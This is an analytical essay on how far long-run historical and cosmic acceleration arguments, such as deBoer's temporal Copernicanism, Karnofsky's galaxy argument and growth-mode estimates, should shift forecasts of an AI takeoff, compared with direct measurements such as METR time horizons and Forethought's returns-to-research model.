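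The argument also assumes that turning points are equally likely in every century, which is hard to reconcile with deBoer's own view of history. He thinks the inventions of roughly 1830 to 1970, from sanitation and electricity to flight, mattered far more than anything since. *We Are (Still) Living in the Long Boring* (2026) adds that someone taken from 1926 to 1976 would hardly recognise the world, while someone taken from 1976 to 2026 would soon feel at home. He may well be right, but those 140 years make up less than 0.05% of his 300,000 years, so people applying his principle in 1830 would have bet heavily against the period he now considers exceptional.

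### Years, people or growth

Alexander's reply in Astral Codex Ten, *Contra DeBoer On Temporal Copernicanism*, draws on an argument by the philosopher Toby Ord. Whether a lifetime is a small part of history depends on the kind of event. Asteroid strikes don't depend on what people are doing, so deBoer's method of counting years suits them. The greatest playwright is more likely to be born in a period when many people are born, so one should count people instead. Inventions depend on the state of technology, so for these Alexander suggests counting economic growth.

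His example is the period since deBoer was born, during which world output rose from about $40 trillion to $120 trillion a year. Two thirds of all growth in absolute terms therefore happened within that one life. Alexander prefers to measure growth in proportions, because going from 10 bushels of corn to 100 is a larger advance than going from 10,000 to 10,100. The share is then

log(120/40) / log(total growth factor)

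Alexander puts it at about 20%, which implies that output has grown roughly 240-fold in total. That is far too low if we count from the start of farming. Roodman's figures show growth of about 46,000-fold since 10,000 BC, and Hanson's formula gives nearly 26 doublings, or more than 50 million-fold growth, since two million BC.

| If events are spread evenly over | Share falling within one recent lifetime |
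|---|---|
| Calendar years | 0.03% |
| People ever born | 7% |
| Absolute growth in output | 66% |
| Proportional growth, Alexander's estimate | about 20% |
| Proportional growth since 10,000 BC, Roodman's figures | 10% |
| Proportional growth since two million BC, Hanson's figures | 6% |

Alexander settles on 15% after also looking at productivity. He then estimates the chance that another change as large as farming or industry comes within a lifetime. There have been two such changes, so he doubles the figure to about 30%. The same step gives about 20% with Roodman's figures and 12% with Hanson's.

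These are rough estimates based on two cases, and they use no evidence about AI. They also depend on continued growth, since the next tripling of output would take about 37 years at 3% a year and twice as long at 1.5%. But all of them are hundreds of times larger than deBoer's. A forecaster who starts with a prior of 20% needs a likelihood ratio of only 4 to reach an even chance, and quite ordinary evidence about AI could provide that.

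DeBoer replies in *To Learn to Live in a Mundane Universe* that by this reasoning, people in the 1810s, 1860s or 1910s had just as much cause to think their times extraordinary. That is true, but people in the 1810s and 1860s were living through the industrial revolution. They would have done better to take the possibility of great change seriously than to expect an ordinary century. The long wait since then is only weak evidence against another transition. If each lifetime has a 20% chance of a new transition, three lifetimes in a row will pass without one about half the time.

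Priors also matter less once someone has looked at the evidence. Alexander points out that only about one person in 2,000 is born in Los Angeles, but a newborn who could see the Hollywood sign from the maternity ward should disregard that figure. A commenter on deBoer's first essay compared relying on the prior to using a plane's safety record to calculate the odds of a crash after a wing has come off.

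The warning about psychological bias still holds. Bostrom noticed that forecasters since the 1940s had been placing human-level AI about twenty years ahead. That is soon enough to attract attention but distant enough to allow for breakthroughs that nobody can yet describe. It may also be about as long as the forecaster's remaining career. This pattern is a good reason to discount people's feeling that their own time is special, but a much weaker reason to discount measurements of what AI systems can do.

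More recently, deBoer offered Alexander a bet that the American economy will stay basically normal until February 2029. He wins only if every condition on a list holds. For example, unemployment must be no higher than 18% and no occupational category may lose half its jobs, according to the terms copied in *zeshen's Shortform* on LessWrong. The economist Arnold Kling, in *AI and the Economy*, gives deBoer about a 60% chance of winning, but expects many or all of the limits to be broken within six or eight years. The limits are wide enough that labour productivity could grow by 6% a year, about three times its usual rate, and the economy would still count as normal. If deBoer wins, that will be evidence against a very fast takeoff in the 2020s, but it will barely affect the argument about great change within a lifetime.

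### Is any view of the future ordinary?

In *All Possible Views About Humanity's Future Are Wild*, Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, tries to answer the objection without estimating how often great changes come. He thinks AI could cause an explosion of productivity by 2100 and soon afterwards allow our descendants, human or digital, to settle the galaxy. He admits that this sounds delusional but argues that the alternatives are strange too.

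Suppose settling the galaxy takes 500 years, or even 100,000, because progress stagnates and civilisations rise and fall many times first. On a chart 1,000 pixels wide that covers 15 billion years, each pixel is 15 million years, so this cautious forecast and Karnofsky's own appear in the same place. The galaxy has been nearly empty for its whole history, and on either forecast we live just before it fills up.

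The remaining possibility is that nobody from Earth will ever settle the galaxy. Space settlement may be impossible, people may not want it, or humanity may destroy itself first. Karnofsky puts the combined chance of such outcomes above 50%, but he thinks calling them overwhelmingly likely would require remarkable confidence about the limits of technology. He would find our situation ordinary if the galaxy were already full of settled planets, or if space travel looked hopeless. Signs of intelligent life elsewhere would change his mind considerably, because whatever stopped those species from spreading would probably stop us too.

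This argument works against someone who rejects a forecast merely because it would make our era unusual. But it gives no reason to favor this century over any other in the next 100,000 years. If settlement were certain to begin within that period and equally likely to begin in any century, the chance of it beginning in this one would be 0.1%. Karnofsky accepts that the slower forecast lacks the urgency of his own.

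Karnofsky needs growth to accelerate to get from 100,000 years to one century. In an interview, *Holden Karnofsky on the most important century*, he says that we are used to constant growth, although growth accelerated through much of our history, and that machines able to do what people do could bring the acceleration back. If the pace of progress doubled every 20 years, the progress that would take 100,000 years at today's pace would take about 235. Roodman and Davidson studied this mechanism. It needs a separate argument, because an empty galaxy is no evidence that growth will speed up.

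Karnofsky explains in a footnote that his chart would look least strange if its axis showed the logarithm of the distance from the year 2100. He rejects that axis because it would build his conclusion into the chart, a mistake that several makers of milestone charts have made.

One version of the typicality objection is aimed at him in particular. *The most important century is not unlikely*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, sets out the argument that a galactic civilisation would contain so many people over such a long time that almost all of them would live far later than we do. A randomly chosen person should then expect to live billions of years from now, so finding ourselves at the start would be an extraordinary coincidence. For those who accept this reasoning, it is evidence against a vast future population, but not evidence that the near future will be quiet, since a catastrophe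 this century would keep the total small just as a long stagnation would. Alexander notes that if the world ended tomorrow, about 7% of all the people who had ever lived would have been alive to see it.

### How much history do these replies need?

None of these replies depends on acceleration from the Big Bang to the present. Karnofsky's reply relies on the age and emptiness of the galaxy, so it would be just as strong if the gaps between evolutionary milestones had been equal.

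Alexander's reply works only if growth sped up at some point. If output had always doubled every 900 years, every lifetime would contain the same proportional growth, and counting growth would give the same answer as counting years. The industrial revolution alone is enough to make the two answers differ, and even Garfinkel accepts that growth accelerated then.

Going further back weakens the reply. In the table, the share falls from 10% to 6% when the record starts two million years ago instead of 12,000, because the extra doublings dilute the recent ones. A defender could offset this by adding earlier transitions, such as the origin of language or of complex cells, but would then be choosing milestones again.

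### What the story does to its audience

Karnofsky writes that the strangeness of claims about our era was probably the main reason he doubted them for many years. Recognizing that our position looks strange on any view was key to changing his mind. Many people probably share his earlier reaction, since growth in the richest countries has been steady for about 120 years and nobody alive has known anything else. A story that makes people question the expectation of steady growth can be useful even if it doesn't support a forecast, because it gets them to look at evidence about AI that they would otherwise ignore.

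The same story can also lead people to conclude too much. In *Ray Kurzweil and the Singularity*, the historian Michael Bess compares Kurzweil's universe to an acorn growing into an oak, with its final form implicit from the start. Bess finds the same idea in the philosopher Hegel and in Teilhard de Chardin, a Jesuit who saw evolution as the universe's progress towards mind. He understands the appeal, because such a story makes past suffering part of an upward struggle. But he considers it a matter of faith, because nobody can stand outside history to check whether it has a goal, so no observation could confirm or refute the claim.

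Bess also thinks Kurzweil lacks a sense of the tragic. In October 1962, the United States and the Soviet Union came close to nuclear war over missiles in Cuba, and a different decision could have ended the upward curve that month. Bess thinks humanity has no destiny, only hard choices that it may get wrong. This criticism applies to the step from "change has sped up" to "change is heading somewhere", not to Kurzweil's dated forecasts about computing, which anyone can check. The step is particularly dangerous in the case of AI. People have little reason to ask whether anyone should slow the next stage down if they believe it is inevitable, or to fear it if they believe it completes a cosmic ascent.

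His other argument, that the acceleration leads to absurdity, is weaker. Kurzweil held that the twentieth century's progress would take 20 years at the pace of 2000, and that the world would make that much progress again in 14 years, then again in seven. Bess keeps halving the interval, and by the fifteenth step a century's worth of progress takes eight hours. But Kurzweil's intervals of 14 and seven years roughly fit a pace that doubles every decade, and on that curve the later intervals shrink more slowly. The next three would be about four and a half, three and a half and three years, and the fifteenth would be about one year, which is still astonishing but no longer obviously impossible.

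Bess adds that every real exponential process burns itself out, and gives a nuclear chain reaction as his example. But that reaction stops only after the explosion. In Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, Alexander makes the general point that trends eventually flatten, but seldom when forecasters start to feel that they have gone on long enough. Year after year, official forecasters expected the growth of solar power to level off, and it kept going.

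He recommends Lindy's law for trends that nobody understands. It is the rule of thumb that a process will last about as long again as it has already lasted. In the form he uses, a trend that is *a* years old has a chance of *x*/(*a* + *x*) of ending within the next *x* years. Rapid progress in AI, which he dates from 2019, then has a 22% chance of ending within two years. By the same rule, the steady growth of rich economies, which has lasted 120 years, has a 20% chance of ending within the next 30, and it could end in a slump as easily as in a boom. The rule is a useful check on certainty that the present pattern will continue or that it is about to break. But we can't use it to decide between the two, because the answer depends on which trend we extend.

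### One great event among many

One can believe in cosmic acceleration without thinking that our own time is its climax. The astrophysicist Eric Chaisson measures complexity by the energy that flows through a system each second per unit of mass, so his account at least follows one quantity throughout. For humans, the figure is about 4 watts per kilogram of body weight for hunter-gatherers, 10 for early farmers, 30 for industrial societies and 50 for the average person today. It took nearly 300,000 years to grow by a factor of 2.5, and then only 10,000 years to grow by a factor of five.

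Chaisson (2014), in *Practical Applications of Cosmology to Human Society*, takes this as proof that cultural change is accelerating, and thinks a technological singularity is real and approaching. Yet he finds "no evidence for an event of singular import" in the data. He counts the origin of life, the first multicellular organisms and the birth of language as earlier singularities, and thinks the next one is unlikely to be more fundamental. He thinks the long rise is probably a series of S-curves, each levelling off as another begins, and he distrusts forecasts in general.

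Chaisson's measure is poorly suited to judging whether AI is special. A military jet scores about 10,000 watts per kilogram and a laptop about 28, which is close to the human brain's score. Chaisson says it measures complexity, not intelligence. So an AI that far surpassed every scientist might not stand out on his graph, and if engineers made it more energy-efficient, it could score lower than today's computers.

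Chaisson offers his conclusion partly as reassurance. He argues that earlier transitions ended in coexistence, so people and machines may end up living side by side. But he also writes that most complex systems in the history of the universe have died out. And even if he is right that AI would be only one more event like the birth of language, that would still be a larger change than any in recorded history.

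## How far should this evidence move a forecast made today?

Today's models of AI takeoff hardly use the long history. They rely on measurements of AI research, most of them less than ten years old, and sceptics mostly argue about the same kind of data. A forecaster could add the milestone lists or the growth modes to such a model, but simple arithmetic shows that the forecast would change little.

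### What goes into a takeoff model

In its model of a software intelligence explosion, Forethought assumes that AI can do all AI research while the supply of chips stays fixed. What happens next depends on one number, *r*, which is how many times AI software doubles each time the total research effort behind it doubles. Doubling the software means getting twice as much thinking out of the same chips.

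In Forethought's toy example, one AI researcher writes a paper a month, and two papers are enough to double efficiency, so the same chips can then run two researchers. Suppose the next doubling needs 6 papers and the one after that 18. The doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress fizzles out. If they need only 3 and 4.5 papers, the doublings take 2, 1.5 and about 1.1 months, and the curve reaches infinity after eight months. Ideas get harder to find in both cases, but progress speeds up if the number of papers grows by less than a factor of two each time. In general, each doubling takes

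2^(1/*r* − 1)

times as long as the one before, which means that doublings get shorter if *r* is above 1.

Forethought estimates *r* by comparing how fast algorithms have improved with how fast the number of researchers has grown. For image recognition, this gives 1.4, with a 90% range from 0.8 to 2.4. Including new capabilities as well as efficiency raises Forethought's best guess for AI software to between 1 and 4. A fixed supply of chips would limit how many experiments the AI researchers could run, which lowers the guess to between 0.5 and 2. That range includes the threshold of 1, so the data don't settle whether an explosion would follow.

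The oldest figures in this work describe American programmers since 1970. The work mentions evolution only in a remark about the limits of intelligence, which doesn't depend on any dates. Humans are probably just the first species on Earth clever enough to do science, not the cleverest species possible, so there is no reason to expect AI to level off near our own ability.

The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, focuses on timing. Its model estimates when a leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) bases this estimate on AI companies' revenue, the length of tasks AI can complete, or coding uplift, which is how many times faster engineers work with AI than without it.

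A simplified version of the model has three parameters. In August 2026, Kokotajlo's median estimates were a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months for the uplift minus 1, and an uplift of 20 at the point of automation. The uplift minus 1 must then grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.25 doublings, or 21 months, so automation would come in May 2028. With a doubling time of 3.5 months, roughly the trend in surveys of Anthropic's staff, the date would be November 2027. The full model is just as sensitive to judgment. The three forecasters who use it had medians of November 2027, January 2029 and January 2030.

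An earlier version had a fault that also affects the milestone curves. In one of its two main scenarios, each doubling of the length of task took 10% less time than the last. As the blogger titotal, in *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*, points out, the doubling times then add up to a finite total:

4.5 months / 0.1 = 45 months

The curve reaches infinity after 45 months, whether AI starts with tasks that take 15 minutes or a nanosecond. The date comes from the choice of curve, as it does with Korotayev's hyperbolas. Lifland and colleagues now prefer to use coding uplift, partly because the exact shape of the curve matters much less with that measure.

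### What METR measured

Many of these forecasts draw on the same source, the AI evaluation nonprofit METR. An AI system's time horizon is how long skilled people need for tasks that the system completes half the time. METR estimates it by timing people on a set of tasks, giving the same tasks to AI systems, and fitting a curve to the systems' success rates. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report that horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. Public models now have horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with answers that METR can check.

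METR's time horizon trend is more reliable than the individual horizons. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that errors in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but changed the doubling time by less than 10%. At 3.6 months per doubling, a 2.3-fold error shifts a forecast date by only about four months. Forecasts would be less reliable if METR had recruited stronger people for the harder tasks, because this could bias the doubling time. ErnestScribbler didn't have the data to check whether this happened.

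Nobody knows how well the trend carries over to work that is harder to grade. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR also asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of them useful. The research group Epoch AI found that AI progress had accelerated on three measures, but these mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers.

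METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) came closer to measuring the feedback itself. Its main result, as summarised by Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, was that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR saw no bottleneck that would stop further acceleration. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations.

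METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. From this, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, estimate that AI alone now speeds up progress by a factor of 1.7. In August, even their most aggressive model put the chance of a speed-up that large by November below 4%. They now all expect that in 2027, unless someone deliberately slows progress, AI will be good enough at research for a company to prefer it to the best human team.

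A surprise like this can move a forecast a long way. If the observation had a 4% chance under one model and a 40% chance under a rival, it shifts the odds tenfold toward the rival. The size of the shift depends heavily on how accurate METR's central estimate is, though. The AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, so a true figure at the bottom of METR's range would hardly have surprised him. A milestone list can't produce such a surprise, because people who doubt an AI takeoff also expect the gaps between milestones to shrink.

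### What the sceptics rely on

Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, argues that an intelligence explosion has a low prior probability and therefore needs very strong evidence. Ordinary exponential growth is often too slow to produce one. Intelligence would take almost 350 years to grow a thousandfold at 2% a year, and 20 years even if it doubled every two years. Most proponents therefore need growth to keep accelerating until machines are far more intelligent than humans. Thorstad cites the population curve of 1960 as a warning that rapid growth often flattens out.

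He also argues that good ideas become harder to find. American regulators approved more than 40 new drugs per billion dollars of research in the 1950s, but fewer than one in the 2000s. Chip capacity doubled about every two years between 1971 and 2014, but only because companies kept increasing their research spending as the productivity of that research fell 18-fold.

The example of chips counts against Thorstad's objection. Since chips improved at a steady rate, an 18-fold fall in research productivity means that annual research effort rose about 18-fold, or 4.2 doublings. Chip capacity doubled about 21 times over the same 43 years, so each doubling of effort produced about five doublings of capacity. In Forethought's terms, *r* was about 5, far above the threshold of 1. If the chips had been able to do the research themselves, progress would have sped up even though ideas were getting harder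 to find. Thorstad's objection would be much stronger with evidence that returns to AI software research diminish far more steeply than returns to chip research did, which may well be the case when the supply of chips is fixed.

Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, accepts more of the case for a takeoff but expects it later. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel 2026), he gives a 10% to 20% chance that AI will set off a powerful software feedback loop within three years, whereas Kokotajlo puts it above 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. He thinks there is too little evidence to be confident that better AI could speed up AI research through many orders of magnitude before the effect ran out. He doesn't base this view on long-run history.

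Even so, Erdil now forecasts a much earlier date than he once did. When he appeared on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast in April 2025, the first chapter of the interview was titled "AGI will take another 3 decades". That would put human-level AI in about 2055, fifteen years later than his current date for full automation. Patel's own forecast has moved even faster. Early in 2026, he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, citing METR's assessment and AI's progress in fields where answers are easy to check. The record of past accelerations did not change while these forecasts did.

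| Forecaster or critic | Main inputs | Oldest data | Use of cosmic or evolutionary history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forethought | Returns to software research, growth in researchers, supply of chips | 1970 | A remark that humans are probably not the limit |
| Lifland and colleagues | Coding uplift, time horizons, revenue | 2019 | None |
| Kinniment and colleagues | Human task times, AI success rates | 2019 | None |
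| Thorstad | Research productivity, required growth rates | 1900 | The gap between humans and mice, as a measure of the leap |
| Erdil | Strength and duration of the software feedback | – | None |

Davidson's 2021 report, which gave long-run growth a real role, is the exception among influential forecasts.

### A worked calculation

A piece of evidence can be useful even if modellers ignore it. A calculation with made-up but reasonable numbers shows how much it could matter.

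Suppose a forecaster gives a 20% chance to a much faster transition within a lifetime. Alexander's method gave about that figure with Roodman's output data, so it already accounts for the jumps in growth that came with farming and industry. Her odds are 1 to 4, or 0.25, and she multiplies them by the likelihood ratio of each new piece of evidence. If the milestone list is worthless as evidence, the ratio is 1 and she stays at 20%. If she is generous, she might think such a list 90% likely if the transition is coming and 60% likely if it isn't. The ratio is then 1.5, which raises the odds to 0.375 and the probability to 27% (0.375 / 1.375).

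But she has now counted some of the evidence twice. The last part of the list contains farming and industry, and her 20% already depends on them. The rule for combining two pieces of evidence is

ratio(economy and list) = ratio(economy) × ratio(list, given the economy)

The last term measures how much the list adds for someone who already knows the economic history. If farming and industry account for a factor of 1.36 out of the 1.5, only 1.5/1.36, or about 1.1, is left for the first cells, the Cambrian explosion and the rest of the list. With a ratio of 1.1, the odds are 0.275 and the probability is 22%.

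The milestone list, Hanson's growth modes, the population curve and the output curve all depend heavily on the same two events, so treating them as independent evidence can move a forecast too far. Someone who gave each a likelihood ratio of 1.5 and multiplied the four together would raise the odds by a factor of about 5, moving a 20% probability to 56%.

Suppose direct evidence about AI, such as METR's measurements, is 60% likely if a much faster transition is coming and 3% likely if it isn't, a ratio of 20. This evidence raises the odds of such a transition from 0.25 to 5 (a probability of 83%) if we leave out the long history, and from 0.275 to 5.5 (85%) if we include it.

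A ratio of 20 may be too high, because AI could get very good at checkable tasks without transforming the economy. If the same measurements are 15% likely without a transition, the ratio is only 4 and the forecast is 50%, or 52% with the list. Lowering the ratio from 20 to 4 moves the forecast by more than 30 percentage points, compared with about two for adding the list.

The direct evidence overlaps too. Lifland and colleagues say METR's assessment was the biggest single reason they changed their minds, and Patel also relies on it. As with Kurzweil's fifteen lists, several forecasts that rest on one assessment provide little more evidence than the assessment alone.

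### Why measurements leave the long history little to do

The choice of starting point isn't what makes the list's effect so small. A likelihood ratio *L* can raise a probability by at most

(√*L* − 1) / (√*L* + 1)

and this happens close to 50%. For a ratio of 1.1, the limit is 2.4 percentage points, whatever else the forecaster believes. For 1.5, it is 10 points.

A more basic reason is that past accelerations bear on AI mainly by suggesting that a feedback loop can outrun diminishing returns, and Forethought's *r* measures whether this is true of AI software. If we knew *r* exactly, the history would add nothing on this point. Alexander argues similarly in Astral Codex Ten that the best forecast of an epidemic comes from knowing how fast the disease spreads and how many people can still catch it.

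We don't know *r* exactly, so a general prior keeps some weight. The usual way to combine two independent estimates of the same quantity is to weight each by one over the square of its typical error. If an estimate from history has three times the error of a direct one, it gets a tenth of the total weight, and if it has ten times the error, it gets about a hundredth. Nobody has worked out what value of *r* the Cambrian explosion would imply, or whether the question makes sense.

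The biggest gap in the direct evidence is that it doesn't show how fast software would improve if computing power stopped growing. Forethought's estimates come from a period when computing power was growing quickly. Economic history can't fill this gap, because people, tools and ideas generally increased together, and the number of researchers never multiplied a thousandfold while their equipment stayed the same.

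### When the long history would matter more

The table shows how the forecast changes with the strength of the direct evidence, always starting from 20%.

| Direct evidence about AI | No list | List with a ratio of 1.1 | List with a ratio of 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 22% | 27% |
| Moderate (ratio of 4) | 50% | 52% | 60% |
| Strong (ratio of 20) | 83% | 85% | 88% |
| Strongly against (ratio of 1/20) | 1.2% | 1.4% | 1.8% |

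A forecaster with no direct evidence has little except history to go on. When Good described the intelligence explosion in 1965, nobody could measure how much AI sped up AI research, so there was less evidence to weigh against broad historical patterns. Anyone who considers today's measurements almost meaningless is in the same position.

The history is also more useful for forecasts over very long horizons, because the AI systems of 2026 are a poor guide to the year 3000 if current methods stall. Two great speed-ups in 12,000 years is one every 6,000 years on average, which gives a 15% chance of at least one in the next thousand years. But Alexander would count growth instead of years. If output grew by 1% a year, it would rise about 21,000-fold in that time, compared with 46,000-fold since 10,000 BC in Roodman's figures. Counting by growth, the same method gives an 84% chance. A forecast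 over such a period therefore depends a good deal on the historical record, but even more on how we choose to measure time.

The effect is largest for a forecaster who had almost ruled out any speed-up. He might be 99% sure that growth rates never change much, and think that if they sometimes do, there is a 20% chance of a much faster transition in his lifetime. His overall forecast is then 0.2%. Now he learns about the industrial revolution. He might give such a record one chance in a thousand of appearing if growth rates never change much, because historians would have to be badly wrong, and a 50% chance if they sometimes do. He should now be about 83% confident that growth rates can change, which raises his forecast to 17%. Direct evidence with a likelihood ratio of 20 would then raise it to 80%. Without the history, the same evidence would have raised it only to 4%.

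The industrial revolution accounts for nearly all of the shift in his forecast in this example. Once he accepts that growth rates can change, the first mammals and flowers hardly matter. If his starting probability had been exactly zero, no evidence could have raised it.

### The four forecasting questions

The calculation above is about whether a much faster transition will happen, and that question has two parts. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, takes METR's assessment of Anthropic as strong evidence that AI will soon automate AI research, but only moderate evidence that progress will then keep accelerating. Progress doubled although computing power was growing no faster than before. That counts against the strictest view of bottlenecks, on which extra research labour makes little difference without extra computing power. Some of the recent speed-up also came from AI becoming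 easier to improve, which Davidson takes as a small sign that the feedback loop is stronger than he had thought. But a shortage of computing power could still slow progress later.

If the evidence has a likelihood ratio of 20 for automation and 3 for acceleration afterwards, someone who starts at 20% on each ends at 83% for automation and 43% for acceleration. A list with a ratio of 1.1 would add one or two points to either figure. The economic record deserves more weight than that, but it is already included in the starting 20%.

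The long history is almost useless for predicting when AI will automate research. A list of past milestones would look the same whether that happens in 2027 or 2040, so the likelihood ratio between those dates is very close to 1. The parameters of timeline models matter far more. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reports that Kokotajlo cut the time horizon he thought an automated coder would need from three years to one. With a doubling time of four months, that change alone brings his forecast date for an automated coder forward by about six months.

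The forecast shifts even more depending on how quickly AI learns to judge whether a research result has real value. This skill is hard to train because it is hard to check. In ronbodkin's model (*AI Takeoff*, 2026), AI surpasses top experts at nearly everything in February 2029 if this skill improves slowly, or in June 2027 if it improves as fast as other research skills. Both dates also assume that nobody deliberately slows AI development, which is a political question.

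History is slightly more useful for judging how much faster the world would change. Forethought's model covers AI software. If the first doubling takes a month and *r* is 0.7, software improves about 30-fold within a year and then improves more slowly. If *r* is 3, the doublings take 30 days, then 19, then 12, until progress hits some limit. Turning either result into a forecast of economic growth requires a separate argument about how fast factories, hospitals and farms would change. The economic record shows that world growth can rise severalfold and stay there, so forecasters shouldn't rule out such a rise in advance. But Hanson's narrower range, in which the economy doubles every one to two weeks, is based on only two or three past speed-ups. That is too few to give the next speed-up more than an even chance of falling within the range.

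The milestone lists have a ratio of 1 for how abrupt the change would be, because they give each change only a single date. Hanson's growth modes include one switch that looks sharp and one that looks gradual, but he has since come to doubt the difference. The details of AI development provide more useful evidence. In August, Lifland and colleagues updated their model to include the time needed to train each new system, which lowered its estimated probability of very fast takeoffs. If Davidson is right, full automation would make AI progress two to three times faster even without a runaway feedback loop. Whether one company would pull far ahead depends partly on how much better its unreleased systems are than its rivals' and how quickly those rivals could copy them.
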